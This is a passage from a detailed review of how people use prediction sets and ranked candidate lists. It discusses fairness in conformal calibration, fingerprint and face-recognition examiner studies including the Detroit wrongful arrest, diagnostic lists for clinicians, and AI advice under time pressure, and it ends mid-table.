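In every task, group-calibrated sets helped groups less equally than marginal sets did. The evidence that sets did harm is much weaker. Only about 6.5% of the test photographs showed older people, which gives roughly 160 answers per treatment. With so few answers, a difference between two treatments has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so the 0.91 for older people could easily be chance. Cresswell and colleagues treat the ratios between groups as descriptive and base their argument on the agreement between the three tasks, which would occur by chance one time in eight.

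The explanation is less well supported than the finding. Across the nine combinations of task and set type, Cresswell and colleagues found that disparate impact was associated with differences in set size and in the share of singletons, but not with differences in coverage or adoption. But much of that pattern comes from the three group-calibrated treatments. The other six combinations in the tables show no clear link between size gaps and unequal benefit. In the biography task, average-k sets were almost the same size for women and men, yet the benefit was as unequal as with group calibration. In the photograph task, average-k sets had a wider size gap than marginal sets but a more equal benefit.

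In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to gather more data. As with people, the benefits were less equal across groups with group-calibrated sets than with marginal ones in all three tasks, but the size of the disparity was very different. For recordings, the larger benefit exceeded the smaller by 79% with the models and by 28% with people. Liu and colleagues then compared five calibration methods on four tasks. In every task, methods with smaller differences in set size between groups tended to give more equal benefits, while those with smaller differences in coverage tended to give less equal ones. Each trend is based on five methods and on models imitating people, so it supports the set-size explanation but does not prove it.

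### Equal set sizes and what they cost

Cresswell and colleagues recommend that designers equalise average set size or the share of singletons across groups, instead of coverage. None of their treatments was designed to do this, so the advice is an inference from the correlations above.

A designer can equalise set sizes across groups by giving each group the threshold that produces the chosen average size. This needs no labelled cases, because a set's size depends only on the scores and the threshold. For the same reason, the procedure doesn't check whether the sets contain the true label.

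Gao and colleagues prove that equal coverage and equal average set size are in general incompatible. If sets need three classes to reach 90% coverage in haze but only one in clear air, using two classes for both puts coverage below 90% in haze and above 90% in clear air. They measured the effect on the photographs that Cresswell and colleagues used. When coverage was equal across groups, sets averaged 1.88 classes for younger people and 2.71 for people of unknown age. Giving every group an average of about 2.17 classes lowered coverage for the unknown-age group by 4.2 percentage points, so its sets would miss the true class in roughly 14 cases out of 100 instead of 10.

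The size gap in that analysis was 0.83 classes, compared with 3.16 in the trial, although both used the same classifier and coverage target. Gao and colleagues cropped the pictures to the person, used a lighter rank penalty and had almost three times as many calibration cases. Some of the unfairness in the trial may therefore have come from how Cresswell and colleagues built their group-calibrated sets, rather than from equal coverage itself. Better tuning and more calibration data are worth trying before accepting lower coverage for a hard group.

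Liu and colleagues favour another compromise, which is to sort the classes into clusters of similar difficulty and calibrate each cluster separately, ignoring demographic groups. This balanced accuracy and equality well in their tests, but language models again made the decisions.

The original argument for equal coverage, in *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019), treats long prediction intervals as useful information. The paper is about intervals for numbers, but its reasoning also applies to sets. A long interval shows that the model has little information about a group, and unequal lengths are a reason to collect more data on that group. Equalising sizes weakens that signal. Sets would still vary in length within the hazy group, but a set of two classes in haze would no longer be as trustworthy as a set of two in clear air, and the operator could not see the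 difference.

Equal coverage applies only to the groups that someone thought to define. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that women and men can have the same overall coverage but very different coverage within particular occupations. Their method adjusts the conformal scores to narrow such gaps while keeping the guarantee for each group. In the aircraft example, a display calibrated separately for haze could still miss one type of aircraft in haze most of the time.

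### If the missing class is the dangerous one

The trials made people choose a class and counted every wrong answer equally, so an error scored the same whether the set omitted the true class or the person overlooked it. In use, the difference may matter a great deal. Someone who sees "bomber" among four names can wait, ask for another sensor or warn others, even if "airliner" looks more likely, but would see no reason on the screen to do so if the set omitted "bomber".

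In the invented haze example, a single threshold produces sets that omit the true class in 15% of cases, and operators pick wrongly from a set that contains it in another 17%. With separate thresholds, which equalize coverage, the rates are 10% and 25.2%. Separate thresholds therefore prevent 5 omissions per 100 aircraft but add 8.2 wrong picks, so they are better if an omission is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong pick. That condition is easily met if operators can act on a possibility they have not chosen. If they must commit to one answer at once, both errors lead to the same wrong action, so the single threshold's shorter sets are better.

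However, danger usually depends on the class rather than on a condition such as haze, so a designer can calibrate by class, giving each type of aircraft its own threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports that marginal sets covered the rare class less than 1% of the time in the most unbalanced data. Calibrating by class raised coverage of rare classes by an average of 61.7 percentage points. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), on diagnosing Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, also gives each diagnosis its own error rate. If a diagnosis has too few calibration cases to set a threshold, every set includes it.

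Calibration by class moves the disadvantage to different cases. The operator doesn't yet know the aircraft's type, so a looser threshold for "bomber" also adds that name to the sets for airliners. If every set includes "bomber", no airliner can get the singleton {airliner}, and singletons helped people most in the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues. People might also learn to ignore a name that appears in every set. The trials on disparate impact did not include sets calibrated by class, so they did not measure either effect.

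Which class is most harmful to leave out of the set also depends on the decision. Leaving out "bomber" is worst when a crew is deciding whether to raise the alarm, and leaving out "airliner" is worst when a crew is deciding whether to fire.

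## Candidate lists in fingerprint and face identification

When police search a fingerprint or face database, the person they want to identify may not be in it, and no threshold can fix that. The computer usually returns a ranked list of candidates anyway. A trained examiner then compares the candidates with the probe (the print or photograph of the unknown person) and decides whether any of them is the same person.

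The software reduces the probe to a numerical template, scores its similarity to every template in the database and lists the highest scorers. This is a top-k list of individual people instead of classes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a benchmark in which leading programs searched 1.6 million police photographs. The right person was among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches, depending on the program, but everyone searched for had a photograph in the database. If only 40% of the people police look for are in a database, even a very long list can't include the right person more than 40% of the time. An aircraft classifier has the same limit when it is given an aircraft of a type that is not among its classes.

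### How rank affects examiners

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's place on the list changes an examiner's judgment. They inserted 3,680 lists into the casework of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each examiner received 160 prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with 20. The examiners had to compare every candidate with the print and call it an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, which made 55,200 comparisons. Dror, Wertheim and two co-authors published the main results in a journal in 2012.

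About half of the lists contained the true match. Dror and Wertheim varied its position so that different examiners saw the same pair of prints at different ranks. In the next table, a miss means the examiner called the true match an exclusion or inconclusive.

| Position of the true match | Missed, lists of 10 | Missed, lists of 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Second of 10, or third of 20 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
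| Eighth of 10, or fifteenth of 20 | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Last | 23.7% | 29.0% | 26.3% |

The match's position in the list had no significant overall effect on how often examiners missed it (p = 0.34). They missed it about as often when it was listed first as when it was listed last. Just under half of the misses were "inconclusive" verdicts, which can be reasonable for a poor print.

Examiners spent longer on a matching print when it came first, and quick comparisons had more misses. In a statistical model that combined rank and time, examiners who compared quickly were more likely to miss a match below first place than one in first place. The model's coefficients suggest that this difference disappeared at roughly the typical comparison time.

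Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners spend less time on lower-ranked prints and therefore miss more of them. The evidence that less time causes the misses is weak, because examiners chose how long to spend, and someone who has wrongly decided that two prints differ will also stop early. A large effect should also have shown up in the overall miss rates. Still, the result is a reason to test the effect of rank again on people who have to hurry, such as air-defence crews.

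The examiners also made 49 false identifications, concentrated in the first two places on the lists. Of these, 37 came from lists on which the examiner had identified more than one candidate, which could not be right and may have been a misclick. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

This could be an effect of rank or of resemblance, since the software puts the closest lookalikes first. Dror and Wertheim argue for rank because some false identifications occurred on lists that had the true match lower down. But the lookalike might have fooled the examiner at any position. There were also very few such errors, with four on the 20-candidate lists and none after the possible slips were excluded. In a second experiment, they shuffled some of the lists, which could have separated the two explanations. False identifications again clustered near the top, but there were only 31, too few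 to analyse the shuffled lists separately.

Later summaries can overstate the result. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) write in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners more often declared a match with whichever print came first, whether or not it was a true match. But the miss rates in the table were no lower for true matches in first place than for those in last place.

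### When the right person is not on the list

White and colleagues studied the Australian Passport Office, where staff compare each applicant's photograph with similar faces from existing passports to catch people applying under a second name. For the experiment, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and produced lists of eight faces. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the other half held only lookalikes. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or answer that the applicant was not there. The researchers showed the faces in random order, so the software's ranking can't explain the errors they found.

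| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work, yet they did no better than untrained people. Their accuracy also did not rise with years of service.

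Error rates were high whether or not the list contained a true match. The specialists' advantage seems to lie in rejecting lookalikes. When the list had no match, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than that of the other groups. When there was a match, they found it about 18 points more often, because they were less likely to pick the wrong face. They were just as likely as the other groups to miss the applicant and answer "not there".

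It is unclear how much of that skill came from training. There were only seven specialists, and people who are naturally good at the task may be more likely to take the job and stay in it. Individual scores among the passport staff and specialists ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on lists like these.

A large database makes the lookalikes harder to reject. In an earlier experiment with ten faces per list, people made errors about 30% of the time, but humans had picked the lookalikes from a much smaller collection, and the photographs of each person were taken minutes apart. White and colleagues attribute part of the difference from their own results to ageing and part to software that can find very similar faces among millions. Dror and Wertheim give a fingerprint example, the false identification of a suspect in the Madrid bombing,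 where a search of tens of millions of prints turned up a remarkably close lookalike. Dror and Wertheim's own experiment used a database of about 3,000 people, so its low rate of false identifications may not hold for a national database.

True matches are also much rarer in practice than in the passport experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Suppose an examiner is right on 69% of lists, whether or not they contain a match, and every fraudulent applicant's older photograph appears on the list. Among 10,000 applications, the examiner would catch about 17 of the 25 frauds and wrongly pick a match for about 3,100 honest applicants. Real examiners would probably become more reluctant to pick a match, but then they would miss more frauds.

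### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit, and five months later the city's police sent stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, the state examiner who ran the search, described it in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union has put online. Coulson ran one still through two programs, and each returned 243 faces. The first program ranked Robert Williams, who was innocent, ninth, and the second did not list him. A third search, of an FBI database, returned no faces. Coulson testified that she did nothing with the information that Williams was missing from the second program's list.

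Coulson compared features such as the nose, ears and lips, and found enough similarities to name Williams as a lead. She could see the similarity scores but said she did not look at them. She usually compares about the first 25 faces if the probe is clear and up to about 150 if it is not, but could not recall how many she compared in this case. A colleague agreed with her conclusion after seeing only the report on Williams and neither of the candidate lists.

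The Detroit police therefore received a single label. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on Williams's behalf, alleges that the report gave no score and no other candidates. The report did warn prominently that it was neither a positive identification nor sufficient grounds for arrest. The matching photograph came from Williams's expired driving licence, and his newer licence photograph had not come up as a likely match.

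According to the complaint, a detective then put the newer photograph in a lineup with five others and showed the lineup to a security contractor. The contractor chose Williams, but had not been in the shop and had only watched the video. The detective's warrant request called the search result a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

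Coulson chose Williams over eight faces that the program had ranked higher, so rank alone does not explain this mistake. One possible explanation is that the state database had no photograph of the thief. In that case, every face on both lists was wrong, and the only correct answer was "none of these".

The lineup then relied on the same resemblance as the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software had searched a large database for people who resembled the man in the video, so it was not surprising that someone comparing six photographs with the same video also chose Williams. In a later Detroit case, *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the ACLU similarly argued that such a lineup surrounds the software's lookalike with people who look less like the suspect. The court granted the defendant summary judgment in August 2025.

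### How well the proposed remedies are supported

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a fingerprint service that is considering removing scores and shuffling candidates, and says that this needs more research. In the second experiment by Dror and Wertheim, the odds of missing a true match were about 47% higher on shuffled lists (p = 0.004). A third experiment found no difference. The examiners did not know that the lists were shuffled, so they may have trusted a meaningless order. Examiners who know about the shuffling might do better. Dror and Wertheim do not recommend shuffling yet, because the software's order also contains useful information.

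Shuffling also requires people to read the whole list. An examiner who stopped after 25 of 243 shuffled faces would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a true match that was on the list. Cutting the list to a manageable length before shuffling it might reduce any bias from rank, but it wouldn't help when the true match is missing from the list. The passport lists were already short and shuffled, and most people still got about half of them wrong.

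**Hiding the scores.** Changing the spread of the scores had no significant overall effect on misses in either of the fingerprint experiments that tried it. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of scores on 149 online volunteers, who compared a suspect's face with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated faces with higher scores as more similar to the suspect, but they chose faces with each score about equally often (34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6% of choices). So far, then, little evidence suggests that hiding scores would prevent false identifications. Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise in which examiners record a decision first, then see the scores and document any change.

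The case for hiding a candidate's criminal record is stronger. In a second task, volunteers saw three faces, each with a randomly assigned biography. They chose the person with similar past convictions 51.2% of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. However, the volunteers were not examiners, and most failed an attention check.

According to Stewart and Kukucka, an experiment by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) showed that longer lists of faces reduce accuracy. For fingerprints, Dror and Wertheim found no difference in misses between lists of 10 and 20, although examiners spent more time on each matching print when the list was shorter. A shorter list also leaves out more true matches. A limit of eight would have excluded Williams, but only because he happened to rank below eighth. None of these experiments tested a list that gets shorter, or is empty, when no candidate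 scores well.

**Offering "none of these".** People need this option whenever the true match may be missing from the list. If they had to pick someone, every list without the true match would produce a false identification. Volunteers in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment could answer "none of them", but 74% in the task with scores and 57% in the task with biographies still chose an innocent person. Every group had that option, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Drawing on eyewitness research, Stewart and Kukucka also recommend reminding people that the culprit may not be on the list.

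They also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, for instance because they had died before the crime. If a list held three real candidates and three equally plausible innocent fillers, about half of all false identifications would be of fillers, and the police could recognise these as errors. This would help measure how often examiners choose wrongly when there is no true match, which is seldom known from ordinary casework.

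**Requiring other evidence.** Detroit settled with Williams without admitting liability, and agreed to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules (Ed White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each lead. Each report must include a warning that any result will be false if the suspect has no photograph in the database. Police may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition lead and a lineup alone, but must also have independent evidence, such as DNA or phone location data. Of these remedies, only the requirement for independent evidence can still stop an error after the software, the examiner and the witness have all picked the same lookalike.

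## Ranked diagnoses shown to clinicians

Doctors used candidate lists long before computers produced them. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first, and the doctor shortens it as test results come in. Jessica Hullman (2024) notes in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* that prediction sets seem to fit this practice, and also the common task of ruling a critical condition in or out. Experiments with doctors have had mixed results, although doctors know their subject, unlike most of the volunteers in the labelling experiments, and this should help them use a list well.

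### Four displays for skin lesions

In an early study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. Each person diagnosed close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions in batches of 28, choosing among seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. They answered first without help and then with one of four displays. The AI, a 34-layer neural network, was right on 80.3% of test images.

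| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, found by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human raters chose each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

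Without help, an answer took 5.6 seconds. Showing the seven probabilities therefore added little time, although people had already diagnosed the same images once. Seeing the images a second time can't explain the gain in accuracy, because people given the malignancy figure or the similar images also looked twice and did not improve. A doctor can't use a single malignancy figure to choose among three malignant diagnoses, so it was poorly suited to this task. Tschandl and colleagues think it might still help with a yes-or-no choice such as whether to take a biopsy.

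No group saw only the AI's top diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show that the other six were needed. When people changed their answer, they almost always changed it to the top one. But people who disagreed with the AI typically kept their own diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third, so the lower ranks did help them judge whether their first idea was still plausible.

The least experienced people changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts. People with less experience generally gained more. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure but showed no clear gain when they were confident (−0.7 points, 95% interval −6.8 to 5.4). Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a confident expert should ignore the AI, but they base this on about 15 experts and used response speed as a proxy for confidence.

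They then tested a faulty AI on 155 people by swapping the probabilities on some images so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median change was a gain of 9.5 points with the genuine output and a loss of 6.3 points with the faulty output, and people at every level of experience were vulnerable. The display had perfect coverage because it always showed all seven diagnoses, but this did not protect people from being misled when a wrong one ranked first.

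The images were also more evenly balanced and less ambiguous than the cases a clinic sees. Each batch held four examples of every diagnosis, although ordinary moles made up 809 of the 1,412 images in the pool. The researchers excluded lesions with ambiguous laboratory reports, where a list might matter most.

Later work also found that less expert clinicians benefit most. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies in which AI support helped all groups of clinicians, especially non-dermatologists. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a newer experiment with the same kind of display. Showing seven probabilities to 41 clinicians raised their accuracy from 69% to 80%, with gains of 17 points for the least competent and 6 for the most competent. The AI alone scored 81%, so the clinicians did not measurably improve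 on its average accuracy.

### Better lists, similar first choices

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to write a full list of possible diagnoses, rather than settle on one as people do in skin-lesion experiments. They tested AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for medical reasoning, on 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles, each with a confirmed final diagnosis.

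Twenty specialists in internal medicine took part. For each case, two of them each wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One, chosen at random, then revised their list using internet search and other reference material, while the other could use AMIE as well as those tools. A specialist in the relevant field, who knew the full case, judged whether each list contained the final diagnosis.

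| | Final diagnosis listed first | Final diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The last column shows top-10 accuracy, the trial's main measure, which was 7.3 percentage points higher with AMIE than with search (p = 0.03). The real advantage may have been larger, because the AMIE group seems to have started with less accurate lists. With AMIE, 73 lists gained the final diagnosis and 11 lost it, compared with 37 and 12 with search. These changes imply that about 31% of the AMIE group's lists contained the diagnosis before any help, compared with 36% of the search group's.

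In the first column, the advantage over search shrinks to 0.9 points, or about three cases in 302. AMIE helped doctors think of the right diagnosis much more often than it helped them put it first.

Top-10 accuracy doesn't measure that difference, because it gives a list the same credit whether the right diagnosis is first or tenth. A doctor who lists ten possibilities with no idea which to treat can score as well as one who is nearly sure. Longer lists also have more chances to include the right diagnosis, and lists averaged 7.6 diagnoses after doctors used AMIE, 6.9 after they used search and 6.4 without help. Like coverage for a prediction set, top-10 accuracy measures whether the right answer is included.

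How often the correct diagnosis is ranked first is also an imperfect measure of doctors' decisions. A doctor may sensibly test first for the fourth condition on the list if it is the one that kills quickly. To learn whether better lists lead to better care, researchers would have to record which tests and treatments doctors ordered. McDuff and colleagues did not ask for this information.

McDuff and colleagues also warn against applying the result to everyday patients, who don't arrive with a neatly written case history. AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a model that Google has since replaced several times, so the 59.1% is a poor guide to what current models can do. The findings on how doctors used the list will probably stay relevant longer. The doctors took about seven minutes to revise each list, and their final lists were worse than those AMIE produced alone, partly, according to McDuff and colleagues,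 because the doctors stayed close to their own first ideas.

### One diagnosis or five

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* reports the direct comparison missing from both experiments. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. A control group had no help. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

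| Display | GPT-4 correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% interval) | Radiologists agreed with GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% first, 80% anywhere | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The list included the right diagnosis more often than the single answer was right, but it did not help radiologists more. Neither display was clearly better than no help. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was sound, and even the lowest figure for the list is twice the highest for the other displays.

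GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 lists, and in three of those seven the right diagnosis was lower on the list. So radiologists still agreed with a wrong first entry when the list included the right answer, much as the clinicians did with the faulty skin-lesion AI. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may seem complete and discourage people from looking beyond it. They did not test this, and the displays also differed in how much reasoning they included.

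The list's poor results may be partly due to GPT-4's errors rather than the list format. Asking GPT-4 for five diagnoses made its first choice less accurate, and the three displays were wrong on different cases, some of which may have been cases where a radiologist would have made the same mistake unaided. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without help. This suggests that much of the problem was the diagnosis GPT-4 ranked first. However, in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors across all the cases, reasoning still did better than the list.

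Language models may be a poor source of diagnosis lists. In a study by Succi and colleagues, reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), they were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad differential. A list written as text by a model also has no coverage guarantee.

### Conformal sets without clinicians

Conformal sets would supply that guarantee, but no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how clinicians make decisions when shown them. The closest experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, withheld doubtful ratings but did not show sets. Researchers have instead checked the sets against labelled images.

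Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, used skin lesions with the same seven diagnoses as Tschandl and colleagues. Their networks were right 77.8% of the time, and they calibrated APS sets on 500 images. Average coverage came out as promised. But the sets covered ordinary moles more often than the target and every other diagnosis less often, including melanoma, the one a doctor would least like to miss. (The paper's often-quotable figures of 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients are an invented illustration, not a measurement.)

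They also tested a two-class task, finding tumour in tissue slides, where the networks were 97.6% accurate. Coverage fell below the target on slides from clinics that had supplied no training images, and recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images restored it. Changing only the proportion of tumour slides also broke the coverage guarantee, which is easy to overlook because each image still looks typical.

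With two classes, prediction sets can meet a coverage guarantee and still be useless. Mehrtens and colleagues compare two ways of reaching 90% coverage. In one, 80% of the sets are correct singletons, 10% contain both classes and 10% are wrong singletons. In the other, 90% contain both classes and 10% are wrong singletons, so the display is wrong whenever it shows a single class. A display that sorted aircraft only into friendly and hostile would have the same weakness.

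In medicine, unlike in the aircraft example, the "true" class may be a matter of opinion. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, had four experts label 438 image patches from cervical smears taken in rural Kenya as normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal or artefact. Agreement between the experts was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement).

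They then made prediction sets with three networks and three conformal methods. At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of patches, depending on the combination, and held 1.6 to 2.5 classes on average. In an average set, 18% to 37% of the classes were ones none of the four experts had chosen. The sets also left out 21% to 32% of the labels that at least one expert had given. Across all settings, a set exactly matched the experts' labels only about a third of the time.

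The exact-match figure is a harsh test. If three experts call a patch normal and one calls it mildly abnormal, the set {normal} counts as a failure, although it may be just what a busy screener needs. Conformal prediction was designed to include one correct label per case, not to reproduce disagreement among experts. The extra classes are a fairer criticism. With only four categories, one extra class is a large part of the list, and Hagos and colleagues worry that a user who finds the right class in a set will also take the others seriously.

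Some of the shortfall in coverage may come from a change in the mix of cases, since severely abnormal patches made up 3.6% of the calibration set but 8.9% of the test set. Hagos and colleagues also tested the networks on images of bone marrow, which belongs to none of the four categories. The prediction sets grew for one network but not for the other two, so a user who treated a long set as the sign of an unfamiliar object would have had no warning from those two. An air-defence crew could have the same problem with an aircraft type outside the classifier's list.

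Rare and serious conditions also leave too little data to check a strict guarantee. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may use too few calibration cases because the guarantee holds on average for any number of them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method for keeping severe treatment errors below a limit. The method could certify a 5% limit for collections of COVID-19 and skin-lesion images, but it could not have certified a 1% limit for any collection, even with no errors. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error, and more when making several such claims at once.

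### When a list changes the next step

A prediction set doesn't show which of its diagnoses is most likely, and Hullman and colleagues call its best use "underdefined". The size of the set often matters less than what the doctor can do next. If every candidate calls for the same treatment, the doctor can start it without knowing which diagnosis is right. If a cheap test can distinguish the candidates, the doctor can use the set to decide which test to order.

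Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, build sets with this in mind. One version of their method starts from the running total of scores that APS uses and adds a cost for each class:

s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + λ · L(y).

ρ(x, y) is the total score of the classes down to and including y, L(y) is their total cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The designer picks λ on one batch of labelled cases and then calibrates the threshold on a fresh batch, which preserves the coverage guarantee. This works when each class has a separate cost, such as the price of a test. When costs depend on the combination of classes, the designer chooses the lowest-cost set that still meets the coverage requirement.

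One example is a patient with squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The standard prediction set contained nine diagnoses, some benign, some malignant and some not tumours, which called for several incompatible treatments. Adding a penalty for including diagnoses from different branches of a disease tree reduced the set to five, all malignant.

The shorter set is easier to act on, which makes it more dangerous when it is wrong. If the lesion is harmless and the set lists five malignant diagnoses, every diagnosis in it supports the same unnecessary operation. The longer set of nine would have left open whether the lesion was malignant. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues scored the sets but did not study what doctors did with them, so nobody knows whether the shorter set's ease of use outweighs this risk in a clinic. In the skin-lesion task that Mehrtens and colleagues studied, grouping the seven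 diagnoses into benign and malignant left most sets uninformative.

The case for further tests also rests mostly on examples. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which covers several cancer classification tasks, conformal sets contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples that the classifier got wrong. The classifier labeled one breast-cancer patient "indeterminate", which would have led the doctor to order more tests and delayed treatment for triple-negative cancer, an aggressive form. The conformal set also included triple-negative cancer, which would have been a reason to pursue both possibilities at once. But no doctor saw these sets, and a set that listed every class would also count toward the 79.7%. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, on lung cancer, recommends treating an ambiguous set as a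 reason for closer monitoring or another test, not for changing the treatment.

Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 doctors to reconsider suspicious lesions they had previously handled in person, this time with the AI's seven probabilities. The doctors were not told that they had seen the patients before. For benign lesions, they switched from cutting the lesion out to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions, with no matching rise in wrong switches for malignant ones. The result is small, and no comparison group took a second look without the AI. Still, the study measured treatment choices, which patients would care about, rather than top-10 accuracy.

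When these doctors can't decide between two diagnoses, they can usually take a biopsy and wait for the laboratory result. An air-defence crew can make a radio call or check a second sensor, but the answer may arrive too late, which would make a list of two candidates much less useful.

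## AI advice under time pressure

In most of the experiments described so far, people could take as long as they liked to answer. An air-defence crew often can't, and time can be short in several ways that strain people differently.

People who only glimpse an object see too little of it, but they may have plenty of time afterwards to decide what it was. In the trial of fixed lists and variable sets, the photographs disappeared after 0.22 seconds, and people could then take their time reading the candidates. A list may help here by suggesting names that fit a vague memory. But if the list appears beside a picture that is about to disappear, reading it leaves less time to look at the picture.

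A deadline gives people less time to compare candidates and check the machine's advice, even if the evidence stays on the screen. The passport staff, for example, had 18 seconds to review eight faces.

An operator watching ten tracks may have a minute for any one of them, but also has to remember which ones are already checked and decide where to look next. A prediction set with one name might let the operator move on, while a set of three might require a second visit. In a related study by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matched missiles to missions under increasing time pressure. They used the automation more often as the pressure rose, but showed no clear change in how they solved the problem.

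### Advice before or after a first answer

The most detailed evidence on deadlines comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), in which online volunteers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as "migraine and thirst and low blood pressure → tranquilizers". Some rules led to an intermediate symptom that another rule used, so people had to reason in steps. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

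The AI recommended one medicine and named an intermediate symptom as its reason. It chose the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. One group of volunteers had no AI. Another saw the advice together with the question ("advice first"), and a third answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer ("own answer first"). For a mixed group, the computer picked one of these three arrangements at random for each question.

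Volunteers under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. In the own-answer-first arrangement, this timer added 20 seconds for reconsidering. Nothing happened to volunteers who ran over, so the deadline was not strict.

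The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were gone, so the untimed blocks were no longer a clean comparison. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with timers or without them. The next table shows its results. Overreliance is the share of cases in which people gave the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or inferior.

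| Arrangement | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per question, no timers | Seconds per question, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
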